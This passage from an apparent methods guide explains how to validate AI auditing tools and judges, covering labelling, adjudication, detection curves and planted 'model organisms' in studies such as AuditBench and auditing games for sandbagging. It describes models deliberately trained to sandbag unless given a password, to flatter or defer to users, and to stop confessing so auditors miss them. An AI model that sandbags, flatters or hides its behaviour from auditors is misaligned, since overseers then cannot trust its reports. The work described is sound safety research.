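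Non-examples help labellers as much as examples do. Here they would include a model that offers warm praise but keeps its objection, and one that changes its mind after the user shows that another part of the program already cleans the input. A harder case is a model that approves the code in its first reply to a confident user. It may have flattered the user or missed the flaw, and a labeller can't tell which from one transcript. A second transcript of the same review, in which the user expresses no opinion, would give some indication. The definition above avoids the problem by requiring an earlier objection, but it misses models that flatter from the start.

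Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) made these choices for *AnswerCarefully*, a set of sensitive questions for testing Japanese language models. They graded replies from 1 (a major safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and counted scores of 1 or 2 as violations. A safe but useless reply, such as an irrelevant answer, got a 3, which was neither a violation nor an acceptable response. Even with written criteria, the scores of any two annotators correlated at only 0.67 to 0.70.

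### Who labels, and what they may see

Labellers have to be able to recognise the behaviour. In the code review example, someone who can't see the security flaw can't tell whether the model gave up a correct objection or a mistaken one. The team could hire programmers, or it could make the task much easier by planting the flaws itself and giving each labeller a note describing them.

Labellers should not see which model produced a transcript, because they may expect worse behaviour from some models than from others. That means removing model names and shuffling the order, although labellers may still recognise a model by its writing style. They should also not see the tool's verdict, score or reasons. Even when these are hidden, labellers who receive only flagged transcripts soon work out that the tool flagged all of them.

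A labeller who sees the tool's verdicts can make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts show the behaviour. The tool correctly flags 70 of them and falsely flags 45 of the rest, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity 95%. A labeller who would otherwise make no mistakes defers to the tool on half of its misses and a third of its false alarms. Fifteen true cases are then labelled negative and 15 negative cases are labelled positive. The tool has flagged 85 of the 100 transcripts now labelled positive, so its sensitivity appears to be 85% and its specificity nearly 97%. The number of positive labels hasn't changed, so the base rate doesn't reveal the errors. Researchers who evaluate medical tests know this problem well, and the STARD checklist for reporting their studies includes whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the test's result.

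At least two people should label each transcript independently, and someone else should settle their disagreements. Suzuki and colleagues had three annotators score each reply and sent it to an adjudicator if the scores differed by two or more points or fell on both sides of the line between 2 and 3. Scores of 2, 3 and 3 therefore went to adjudication, but 4, 4 and 5 did not. This concentrates the extra work on cases where the verdict is in doubt. Their adjudicator had written the guidelines, which probably made the final labels more consistent. But the labels for the hardest cases then reflect the author's own reading, even though a definition should be clear enough for other people to apply without the author's help.

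The team should save the original labels before adjudication, with an identifier for each labeller. Once everyone has settled on one label per transcript, agreement is 100% by construction and can't be used to judge how clear the definition was. The original labels also show which part of the definition labellers applied differently. If most disagreements are between levels 1 and 2, for instance, the team can rewrite that boundary and try it on fresh transcripts.

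### What happens to the hard cases

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) checked three automatic judges in this way. Two authors independently labelled 240 responses to harmful requests as safe, harmful, or ambiguous (which included partial compliance). They chose the same label for 193 responses (80%), with a kappa of 0.70, and agreed on whether a response was harmful in 213 cases. After they settled all their disagreements, 74 responses were safe, 58 were harmful and 108 were ambiguous.

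The judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so Park and colleagues compared them with the human labels on the 132 unambiguous responses. GPT-4o matched 103 of these (78%), Llama-Guard 102 (77%) and HarmBench's classifier 88 (67%). These figures leave out the other 45% of responses, but a judge in use has to give a verdict on every response.

Including the ambiguous responses requires a rule for labelling them. If they count as harmful, 69% of the 240 responses are harmful, and if they count as safe, 24% are. The two rules give opposite correct labels for all 108 ambiguous responses, so GPT-4o can't agree well with both. Whatever verdicts it gave on them, its overall agreement would be about 65% or lower under at least one rule. Anyone who reads only the 78% figure wouldn't know that the result depended heavily on a decision about partial compliance.

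Park and colleagues deliberately included many responses on which the automatic judges had disagreed, so an ordinary sample would probably contain fewer ambiguous cases and be easier for the judges. They also warn against reading the proportions as attack success rates. A validation set with fewer hard cases will still contain some, and dropping those the labellers disagreed about usually makes a tool look better, because it is most likely to get the same cases wrong.

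### When the labellers are wrong

Careful labellers still make mistakes, and the calculation counts their mistakes as the tool's errors. Suppose the tool has a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose also that a single labeller recognises 90% of true cases and wrongly sees the behaviour in 2% of the others, and that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the tool's.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts (2%) show the behaviour. The labeller correctly marks 180 of them as positive, but also wrongly marks 196 of the other 9,800. The tool flags 162 of the 180 and about 10 of the 196, which is 172 of the 376 transcripts labelled positive. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 46%, but most of its apparent misses are transcripts that the labeller marked wrongly.

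| Base rate | Apparent sensitivity, one labeller | Apparent sensitivity, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 90% |
| 10% | 76% | 89% |
| 2% | 46% | 85% |

The error comes from the labeller's false positives, which outnumber the true cases when the behaviour is rare. The tool flags most of the cases that the labeller misses, and these count as false alarms, so the tool's specificity looks slightly too low. Labelling more transcripts would make the 46% figure more precise but wouldn't correct it.

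If the labeller and the tool make the same mistakes, however, the tool can look better than it is. Suppose there are 200 true cases of the behaviour. The labeller makes no false positives but overlooks 20 subtle cases, and the tool misses the same 20 and 18 others. The tool's true sensitivity is 81%, but the 20 subtle cases aren't labelled positive and so aren't counted, and the tool appears to have caught 162 of 180, or 90%. An imperfect reference can therefore make a tool look worse or better than it is, depending on whether people and the tool find the same cases hard.

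### How many people should label each transcript

The right-hand column of the table shows how much two more labellers can help if they make their mistakes independently. But with a fixed budget, more labels per transcript mean fewer transcripts. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* by simulating a comparison of two models against human ratings. Model A answered as the human raters would, while model B's answers contained some noise. Using five sets of real ratings, they varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. They looked for the smallest total number of labels at which a statistical test could detect that A was better.

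The answer depended mostly on how the comparison used the ratings. Accuracy measured only whether a model matched the most common human rating, while total variation compared the full spread of ratings and so distinguished a 6–4 split from a 10–0 split.

| Ratings | Accuracy: labels needed (raters per item) | Total variation: labels needed (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
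| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Point of view of tweets about jobs | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job changes mentioned in tweets | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise this as showing that the usual three to five raters are often too few, that reliable results often take more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the split between items and raters suits the measure. They recommend more items for comparisons with the majority answer. This advice is more relevant to validating a judge, because sensitivity and specificity compare a tool with one settled label. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also supports using more items. In its experiments, rating a set of documents once each gave more stable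 rankings than rating half as many twice each.

But neither study shows that a single labeller is safe for validation, because both looked at whether an evaluation could reliably rank systems. Noisy labels lower both systems' scores, yet with enough items the better system still scores higher. Validation needs the actual error rates, and adding items doesn't remove the bias that turned 90% into 46%.

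A follow-up study also makes the advice to use few raters look less secure. The first simulation treated every rating as if it came from a different person, but the same people usually label many items, and a strict labeller is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20, and keeping those batches together raised the number of labels needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. On the chatbot conversations and the cross-cultural data, accuracy now needed 5,000 to 10,000 labels, with 40 to 100 raters per item, even when the simulation did not track raters. Many published datasets leave out rater identifiers, so nobody can check them for this effect.

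A reasonable compromise for validating a judge is to have two people label every transcript and a third person label only the ones they disagree on. For yes-or-no labels, this gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third label can't change the outcome when the first two match. If the first two people disagree on 11% of transcripts, as Park and colleagues' raters did about whether a response was harmful, 1,000 labels cover about 470 transcripts, compared with 333 if three people label every one. The third person has to label without seeing the earlier labels. Spreading the work over several people is also better than having the same pair label everything. Whether 470 transcripts are enough depends on how many of them show the behaviour.

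### Estimating errors without a perfect labeller

If several people have labelled the same transcripts, their pattern of agreement contains some information about how accurate each of them is. Latent class models use it. They treat the true state of each transcript as unknown and estimate the base rate and every rater's sensitivity and specificity together. For a given set of labels on one transcript, the model is:

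P(labels) = base rate × P(labels if present) + (1 − base rate) × P(labels if absent)

This method multiplies the raters' individual probabilities to calculate how likely their combined labels would be if the transcript were a true case, and how likely if it were not. With three raters who each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a base rate of 10%, a transcript that two of the three label positive has a 79% chance of being a true case, whereas a majority vote would count it as certain.

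Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating true labels from several raters' judgements in 1979, using several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. The method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive, so an unreliable rater's label counts for less. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

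This works only if the data provide at least as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. Two raters who each answer yes or no produce four possible patterns, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the base rate. Three raters give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different base rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. They had to assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. For an AI judge, the two populations might be transcripts from two target models, but this assumption would be risky because judges' accuracy often differs between models.

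Both methods also assume that raters make their mistakes independently once the true state is fixed, which allows the model to multiply their probabilities. Hard cases violate this assumption, because a subtle example of sycophancy is more likely to mislead all the raters. Suppose, in an extreme case, that the three raters are one careful person and two copies of the same judge that always agree. If the labels vary at all, the only estimate that fits is that both copies are perfect and every disagreement is the person's mistake. Different language models are not exact copies, but they share errors, so adding more of them as raters can make the estimates worse.

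The assumption can't be tested with only three raters, because the model has as many unknowns as the data have independent numbers. A fourth rater gives 15 independent numbers for 9 unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal some violations. Even a good fit doesn't show that the hidden category is the target behaviour. If all the raters mistake friendliness for sycophancy, the model will estimate how well they detect friendliness. Latent class estimates are most useful as a check on the adjudicated labels, especially when the raters are people with different backgrounds.

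### Cases with more than one defensible label

All of this assumes that each transcript has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when a careful rater could reasonably choose more than one. Raters are usually told to pick just one, and people and language models may make that choice differently.

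Suppose 100 people are asked whether a reply is toxic. Thirty would accept only "yes", 30 would accept only "no", and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If 30 of those 40 choose "no", the vote is 60 to 40 against. A judge that interprets the reply in the same way but tends to output "yes" in doubtful cases would be marked wrong. Another reply might get the same vote because 60 people would accept only "no" and 40 would accept only "yes". Yet 70% of people would accept "yes" for the first reply, and only 40% would for the second.

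Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, instead of making them pick one, as is usual. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using the fuller labels.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how the choice of judge can change on real data. It used online comments from a dataset that combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. If up to 20% of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were closest to the human ones. At 30% or more, Mistral Small's were closest. The true percentage can't be determined from the dataset because it doesn't separate the two answers.

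Another remedy for yes-or-no questions, which requires fewer ratings, is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as good for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Raters' careless mistakes had less effect than forced choices on which judge ranked best, but they could seriously distort estimates of how common the behaviour was. The simulated items were unusually contested, so the exact reduction in ratings may not carry over to ordinary transcripts.

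Labellers should use "maybe" when both labels fit the definition, and they need a separate way to say they lack context or expertise. For a tool that answers only yes or no, the team can calculate sensitivity and specificity twice, counting the "maybe" cases first as positive and then as negative, and report how many there were. If the two pairs of rates differ widely, the definition still leaves an important decision to whoever reads the transcript.

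## Testing a whole tool on models with planted behaviours

Labelled transcripts show how accurately the judge scores them, but not which behaviours the auditor failed to elicit. Suppose the target model in the code review example gives in only to impatient users, but the auditor always plays a patient one. Then the audit misses the sycophancy, even though the judge and the labellers agree on every transcript, because none of the transcripts contains it.

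To count such misses, researchers train or prompt a model to show a chosen behaviour, creating what is known as a model organism. They then run the same audit on the model organism and on an unmodified copy. A flag on the model organism is a detection, and a flag on the copy is a false alarm, provided that the copy really lacks the behaviour. The audit's sensitivity and specificity are therefore shares of models, not of transcripts.

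### Planting, confirming and hiding the behaviour

The simplest way to plant a behaviour is to describe it in the system message and tell the model to act accordingly. This needs no training, but the behaviour may also appear in conversations where it doesn't belong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. Models that were only given instructions showed the habit in up to 12.5% of replies to unrelated prompts, compared with at most 1% for models trained directly. Training can use example conversations that show the behaviour, pairs of replies in which the one showing the behaviour is marked as better, or invented documents that describe a model behaving this way.

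The next step is to confirm that the behaviour is there, using evidence that doesn't come from the tool under test. If a team kept only the planted models in which its tool found the behaviour, it would discard the misses it was trying to count. In the code review example, people could read the model's replies to a few dozen impatient users and a few dozen patient ones. They should do the same for the unmodified copy, which may also give in.

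Some behaviours allow stronger proof. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) planted sandbagging (doing worse on a test than one is able to). Their models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on one or more tests. This gap showed that the model had the ability but was not using it.

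The team then has to hide the behaviour from the tool. If instructions in a system message plant the behaviour, neither the auditor nor the judge must see them. Trained models can also reveal that they have been altered. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in 56 models. Many readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained the models further to stop them confessing. A mistake in some of this extra training data taught about half the models to continue past the end of their reply and invent the user's next message. The worst-affected model did this in 66% of test responses, so an auditor could have told it from a normal model without noticing the planted behaviour. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

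Finally, the team runs the audit on both models with the same scenarios and settings, ideally without the person in charge knowing which is which. The team needs to decide in advance how to turn the transcript scores into one verdict about each model, using a rule such as "flag the model if at least 3 of 100 transcripts score 7 or more".

### AuditBench

All 56 models in AuditBench began as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The 14 planted behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour was planted in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it (example conversations or invented documents) and two ways of training the model not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios that should bring out its behaviour, and all 56 showed it more strongly than the original Llama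 did.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could chat with the model and set system messages, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it narrowed its findings to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model decided that any of the ten captured the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 configurations had 16 runs per model, or 896 runs across all the models.

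| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which adjusts the model's internal activations | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that starts the model's replies for it, on many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model write the user's messages, in many generated contexts | 53.2% |
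| Chat and a tool that has the model continue plain text, from many generated openings | 58.0% |

The last three tools succeeded because of the generated prompts. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs. The agent never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Petri looks slightly worse than useless in this table, but the results for two behaviours show how much the average hides.

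| Planted behaviour | Default agent | Agent with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Both together | 77 of 128 runs | 78 of 128 runs |

Petri more than doubled the success rate for deference and cut it by over a third for animal welfare, though neither change is visible in the bottom row. Petri's longer conversations probably helped to bring out deference, which single questions revealed only some of the time. On animal welfare, Petri seems to have distracted the agents. Those that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

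The 30.9% depends on how well an agent could work out the planted behaviour from Petri's output, so it is not Petri's own sensitivity. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the first version of Petri with its 106 default seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage, and gave the agent the 50 transcripts per model that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. For a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, the summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy and failed. To measure Petri's sensitivity to deference, a team would write seeds for deference and use Petri's own score as the verdict. It would also need more models, because the 64 runs for each behaviour come from only four models.

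How a model was trained mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had training that explicitly penalised confession. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the harder group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easier group could report more than twice the sensitivity they would find on the harder group.

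### Models with nothing planted

AuditBench did not measure specificity. Its agents audited only models with planted behaviours, and the original Llama served as a baseline for how strong those behaviours were. The agents could not have reported that a model had no planted behaviour, because their instructions said that it had one and told them to find it. They also had ten guesses, nine of which could be wrong without penalty. An agent that always guessed flattery as one of the ten would succeed on every model with planted flattery without learning anything about the model.

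The existing runs could give a rough idea of how often agents raise false alarms. For each behaviour, 52 of the 56 models have something else planted, so one could count, for example, how often agents wrongly guess deference on the 52 models where it wasn't planted. However, some of the behaviours overlap, and Llama had habits of its own that the researchers did not remove. A better test would be to have agents audit models with nothing planted, without telling them whether there is anything to find.

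Taylor and colleagues did include clean models. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activations. The second team found one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models, so it classified only one of the five correctly, with a sensitivity of 1 in 2 and a specificity of 0 in 3. In a second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

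These were human investigators using several tools, and Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, counting a trial round, are too few to estimate detection rates. The game still shows why the choice of clean models matters. Benign models could not score more than five percentage points below the models they came from, but they could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious. An unmodified copy is the easiest clean model to recognise. A fairer set would include copies trained a similar amount on something harmless, so that a tool can't succeed just by detecting that a model has been modified.

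### Two tests of Bloom

Bloom, Petri's companion tool for measuring a single behaviour, reports an elicitation rate, which is the share of transcripts that its judge scores at least 7 out of 10.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, tested the whole process on ten behaviours. For each one, they compared a Claude model instructed to show the behaviour with the same model without those instructions. They generated 50 transcripts from each version, repeated this three times, and hid the instructions from the models that ran and scored the conversations. The instructed version scored clearly higher for nine of the ten behaviours.

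For the tenth behaviour, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the unmodified model promoted itself about as often as the planted one. Bloom may therefore have been right about both models, and the pair couldn't be used to measure errors because neither model was free of the behaviour. To avoid this problem, the researchers had switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 for behaviours they already knew Sonnet 4 showed.

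A result of nine out of ten does not mean that Bloom has a sensitivity of 90%, because Gupta and colleagues looked for a gap between two models' scores. A developer auditing a new model usually has no version without the behaviour to compare it with, and so needs a cut-off score. The right cut-off may differ between behaviours. According to Bloom's own summaries, the unmodified models showed concerning levels of emotional bonding in 40% of conversations but subtle sabotage of safety research in only 14%. The test was also easier than AuditBench in one important way, because Bloom was given the behaviour to look for and wrote its scenarios from the same text that was used to instruct the planted model. Sycophancy that arises naturally may not match the developer's description so closely.

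In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly used synthetic models to check a tool for scoring emotional support. The tool's results matched 13 of 16 predictions about how the models should rank. This too is evidence that a tool responds to the right thing, but it doesn't measure the tool's error rates.

Bloom's results also depended on which model ran the conversations. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four different models and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge each time. For the behaviour of growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, GPT-5 produced a gap of only about one point between the planted and unmodified models, while the other three produced gaps of around six. Checking the judge against human labels would not have revealed this problem, because the judge was the same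 in every case. The researchers' impression was that GPT-5 simulated complex coding environments best, so the best model for running the conversations may depend on the behaviour.

The second test compared scores from Bloom's judge with scores the researchers gave 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation was 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring because Bloom counts scores of 7 and above. Both models probably had an advantage, since the researchers had refined the judge's prompt by correcting these models' mistakes.

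But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four, and some of those did not show it. If two transcripts show sabotage, the judge's measured sensitivity to sabotage can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The 0.86 is evidence that the judge generally ranks worse transcripts above better ones, but it is almost no evidence of how well the judge detects any single behaviour.

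Later work built with Bloom has the same weakness. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used Bloom to help write a benchmark of 37 behaviours and compared its judge with human raters on 50 scenarios. The correlation was 0.84, but the judge and the raters agreed only 70% of the time on whether a model had passed, failed or was borderline. Petrova and Burden deliberately included 30 scenarios with middling scores, which would have lowered the agreement rate. The judge scored only 8 of the 50 scenarios as clear failures, so at least 29 of the 37 behaviours had no clear failure in the check.

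Gupta and colleagues also had judges score the same 50 transcripts five times each. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied a lot for some behaviours, including self-preservation. This variation matters most near the threshold, where a transcript could count as self-preservation on one run and not on the next. Averaging several scores would reduce the variation, but it would not correct the mistakes of a judge like Sonnet 4, which would repeat them on every run.

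### Detection curves

Auditing a model that always shows a behaviour is much easier than auditing one that shows it occasionally. A detection curve plots the chance of catching the behaviour against how often it appears. Part of the curve can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the behaviour appears in 1% of an audit's scenarios and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8. Each scenario then has a 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% chance of producing a correct flag. The chance of at least one correct flag in n scenarios is 1 minus the chance of none:

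P(at least one correct flag) = 1 − (1 − base rate × sensitivity)ⁿ

For 100 scenarios this is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%, and for 300 it is 91%. The curve below shows the same calculation for other base rates.

| Scenarios that bring out the behaviour | 100 scenarios | 300 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 70% |
| 1% | 55% | 91% |
| 2% | 80% | 99% |
| 5% | 98% | more than 99.9% |

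An audit of 100 scenarios therefore has a 95% chance of a correct flag only if the behaviour appears in at least 3.7% of them. The planted behaviours in Bloom's test were far more common than that. Even for a model that gave purely positive feedback only to Anthropic's researchers, 24% of the scores in Bloom's summary were between 7 and 9. Telling such a model from a clean one is weak evidence of how well Bloom would detect a behaviour that appears once in a hundred conversations.

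Running more scenarios also produces more false alarms. If the judge correctly clears 99% of harmless transcripts (a specificity of 0.99), a clean model has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false flag in 100 scenarios and a 95% chance in 300. An audit that flags a model after a single flagged transcript would therefore wrongly flag most clean models. Even with a specificity of 0.999, the chance of a false flag in 300 scenarios is 26%.

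If people check every flag and discard the false ones, the percentages in the table are the audit's success rates. Otherwise the audit has to rely on the number of flags. In the example, the planted model gets a flag, correct or false, in about 1.8% of scenarios, and the clean model gets one in 1%. In 100 scenarios that is roughly two flags against one, which is too small a difference to judge the models by. With 1,800 scenarios, an audit that fails any model with 26 or more flags would catch the planted model about 89% of the time and wrongly fail the clean one about 4% of the time.

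This arithmetic holds only if every scenario is a separate chance to bring out the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found that repeats of a scenario often are not, because some scenarios brought out the behaviour nearly every time and others almost never did. Bloom also has a setting that writes one new scenario for every five and makes the rest variations. Suppose 1% of scenarios always bring out a behaviour, the others never do, and the variations make no difference. A set of 100 then contains only 20 different scenarios, and the chance that any of them brings out the behaviour is 18%, however good the judge is. Counting them as 100 separate scenarios would have given 55%.

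### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because they usually come from a short period of training aimed at one thing, while natural behaviours develop out of everything a model has learned. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training can leave traces in a model, and some of their best results seem to depend on such traces. The tool that had models continue plain text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because the models reproduced what they had read. Another model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model favoured Anthropic's researchers. Those invented users echoed the model's training data, a clue that a natural behaviour might not leave.

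Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how easily a planted habit can be found when the habit is equally strong. They planted each of three habits using seven methods and adjusted the training until the habit appeared at nearly the same rate in each version. Techniques that examine a model's internal activations still found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others. The habit was often harder to find when the model had acquired it during its normal preference training, which is probably closer to how natural behaviours arise. It was generally much harder still to find when the model had learned it from the replies of another model with the planted habit.

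Petri and Bloom work from transcripts alone, so these results may not carry over to them. AuditBench included tools that work from transcripts, but it did not match the strength of the behaviour across training methods. It is still unclear how much the training method affects a transcript-based audit when the behaviour is equally strong.

Damage from the training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find, so a tool's sensitivity to planted behaviours isn't necessarily an upper limit on its sensitivity to natural ones. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models that had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Their training rewarded a bare "yes" or "no", so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one, which left the auditor with less evidence.

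Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models with planted demographic biases in their medical answers. Among models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy tended to mention the bias more in their written reasoning. Among models with a gender bias, a technique that reads internal activations tended to detect less of the bias in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they make it hard to say in advance whether a planted model is too easy or too hard to audit. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning, the more likely an audit based only on its replies was to find it (correlation 0.79). Natural behaviours that a model never puts into words could therefore be harder to find than most planted ones.

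Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a planted model:

- The behaviour should appear reliably when its trigger is present and rarely otherwise.
- The model should keep its general knowledge and conversational ability.
- Its outputs should look natural. For example, a classifier shown the model's solutions to maths problems should do no better than chance at telling them from the original model's.

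All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported on conversational ability. Yet Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, found that many published planted models had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. Better training can reduce the damage. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) used documents, then example conversations, then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its behaviour. General abilities stayed almost intact, and the loss of consistency was much smaller than in the models Arcadia Alignment had tested. Most of that loss came from the first two stages.

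A planted model that meets these criteria is more plausible, but it will often still show its behaviour far more strongly than a natural one would. A team can therefore plant the same behaviour at several strengths, for instance in 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of relevant conversations, and measure how often the audit flags each version. The resulting detection curve shows the weakest form of the behaviour that the audit can reliably detect. Its point at zero is the false-alarm rate, measured on the clean model.

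Wang and colleagues' work suggests one way to do this, although they used it to make models more natural. They mixed the planted model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with the original model's:

mixed weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

Setting q to 1 gives the planted model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. The behaviour did not weaken in proportion to q. In one model with an age bias, the biased answer was as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it fell below the researchers' minimum only at 0.6 and lower. The team therefore has to measure how often the behaviour appears at each setting rather than infer its strength from q.

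Comparing the measured curve with the calculated one can show where an audit fails. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of the conversations that the team used to confirm it, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8. An audit of 100 scenarios should have a 98% chance of producing a correct flag. If only 60% of such audits produce one, the scenarios are bringing out the behaviour about 1.1% of the time, assuming the judge is as accurate as before. In that case, better seeds or a different auditor would help more than a better judge.

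A weakened planted behaviour is still planted, however, and may keep the same traces of its training. Using several planting methods and reporting each result separately gives some idea of how much this matters, and AuditBench's 51.3% and 22.2% suggest that the differences between methods can be large. Natural behaviours are more direct evidence where they exist. For example, self-promotion spoiled one of Bloom's ten comparisons because the unmodified model also scored high, though nobody had planted the behaviour in it. But the researchers confirmed this by reading Bloom's transcripts, so the same check can't find natural behaviours that Bloom fails to bring out.

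## Reference standards for graders of capability

Graders of capability can have firmer reference standards than judges of safety behaviours, though even the firmest have gaps. To find out whether a model fixed a bug or booked a flight, people can often run the code or look in the airline's database. They usually have to use their own judgement to decide whether it was sycophantic.

A grader makes a false positive when it gives credit for wrong work, or for a right answer that the model got by cheating. It makes a false negative when it gives no credit for correct work, often because the work is in a form the grader's author did not expect.

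If a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, false negatives matter more than false positives. Suppose the developer adds safeguards to any model that solves at least 20% of 50 hacking tasks. A model solves 12 (24%), but the grader recognises only 60% of correct solutions and so credits about 7 (14%). The developer then releases the model without the safeguards it needed. False positives would have led to unnecessary safeguards, which is usually a less harmful mistake. False positives matter more when the claim is that a model can do a programmer's job.

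### Proofs and executed outcomes

The strongest reference is a computer-checked proof. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms. The program will almost never accept an invalid proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A slip in a definition can make the assumptions impossible to satisfy, and then the theorem is trivially true. So a person still has to read the statement, though not the proof. A grader that accepts only formal proofs gives no credit for a correct argument in ordinary prose.

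For tasks that change something in the world, the best reference is usually the change itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells the user their flight is booked. Success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Even this check can miss a success, as when Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

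Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Language models answered requests using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The benchmark's stored references were mostly descriptions of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not contain the answer. Gurram scored the same traces in three ways:

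- A text-matching heuristic passed an answer if it shared certain words with the reference.
- Three language models compared the answer with the reference and took a majority vote.
- A validator, which used no language model, recomputed what the tools should have returned. It then checked which tools had run and with what inputs, what they had changed, and whether the facts in the answer matched.

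| Model | Validator | Heuristic | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
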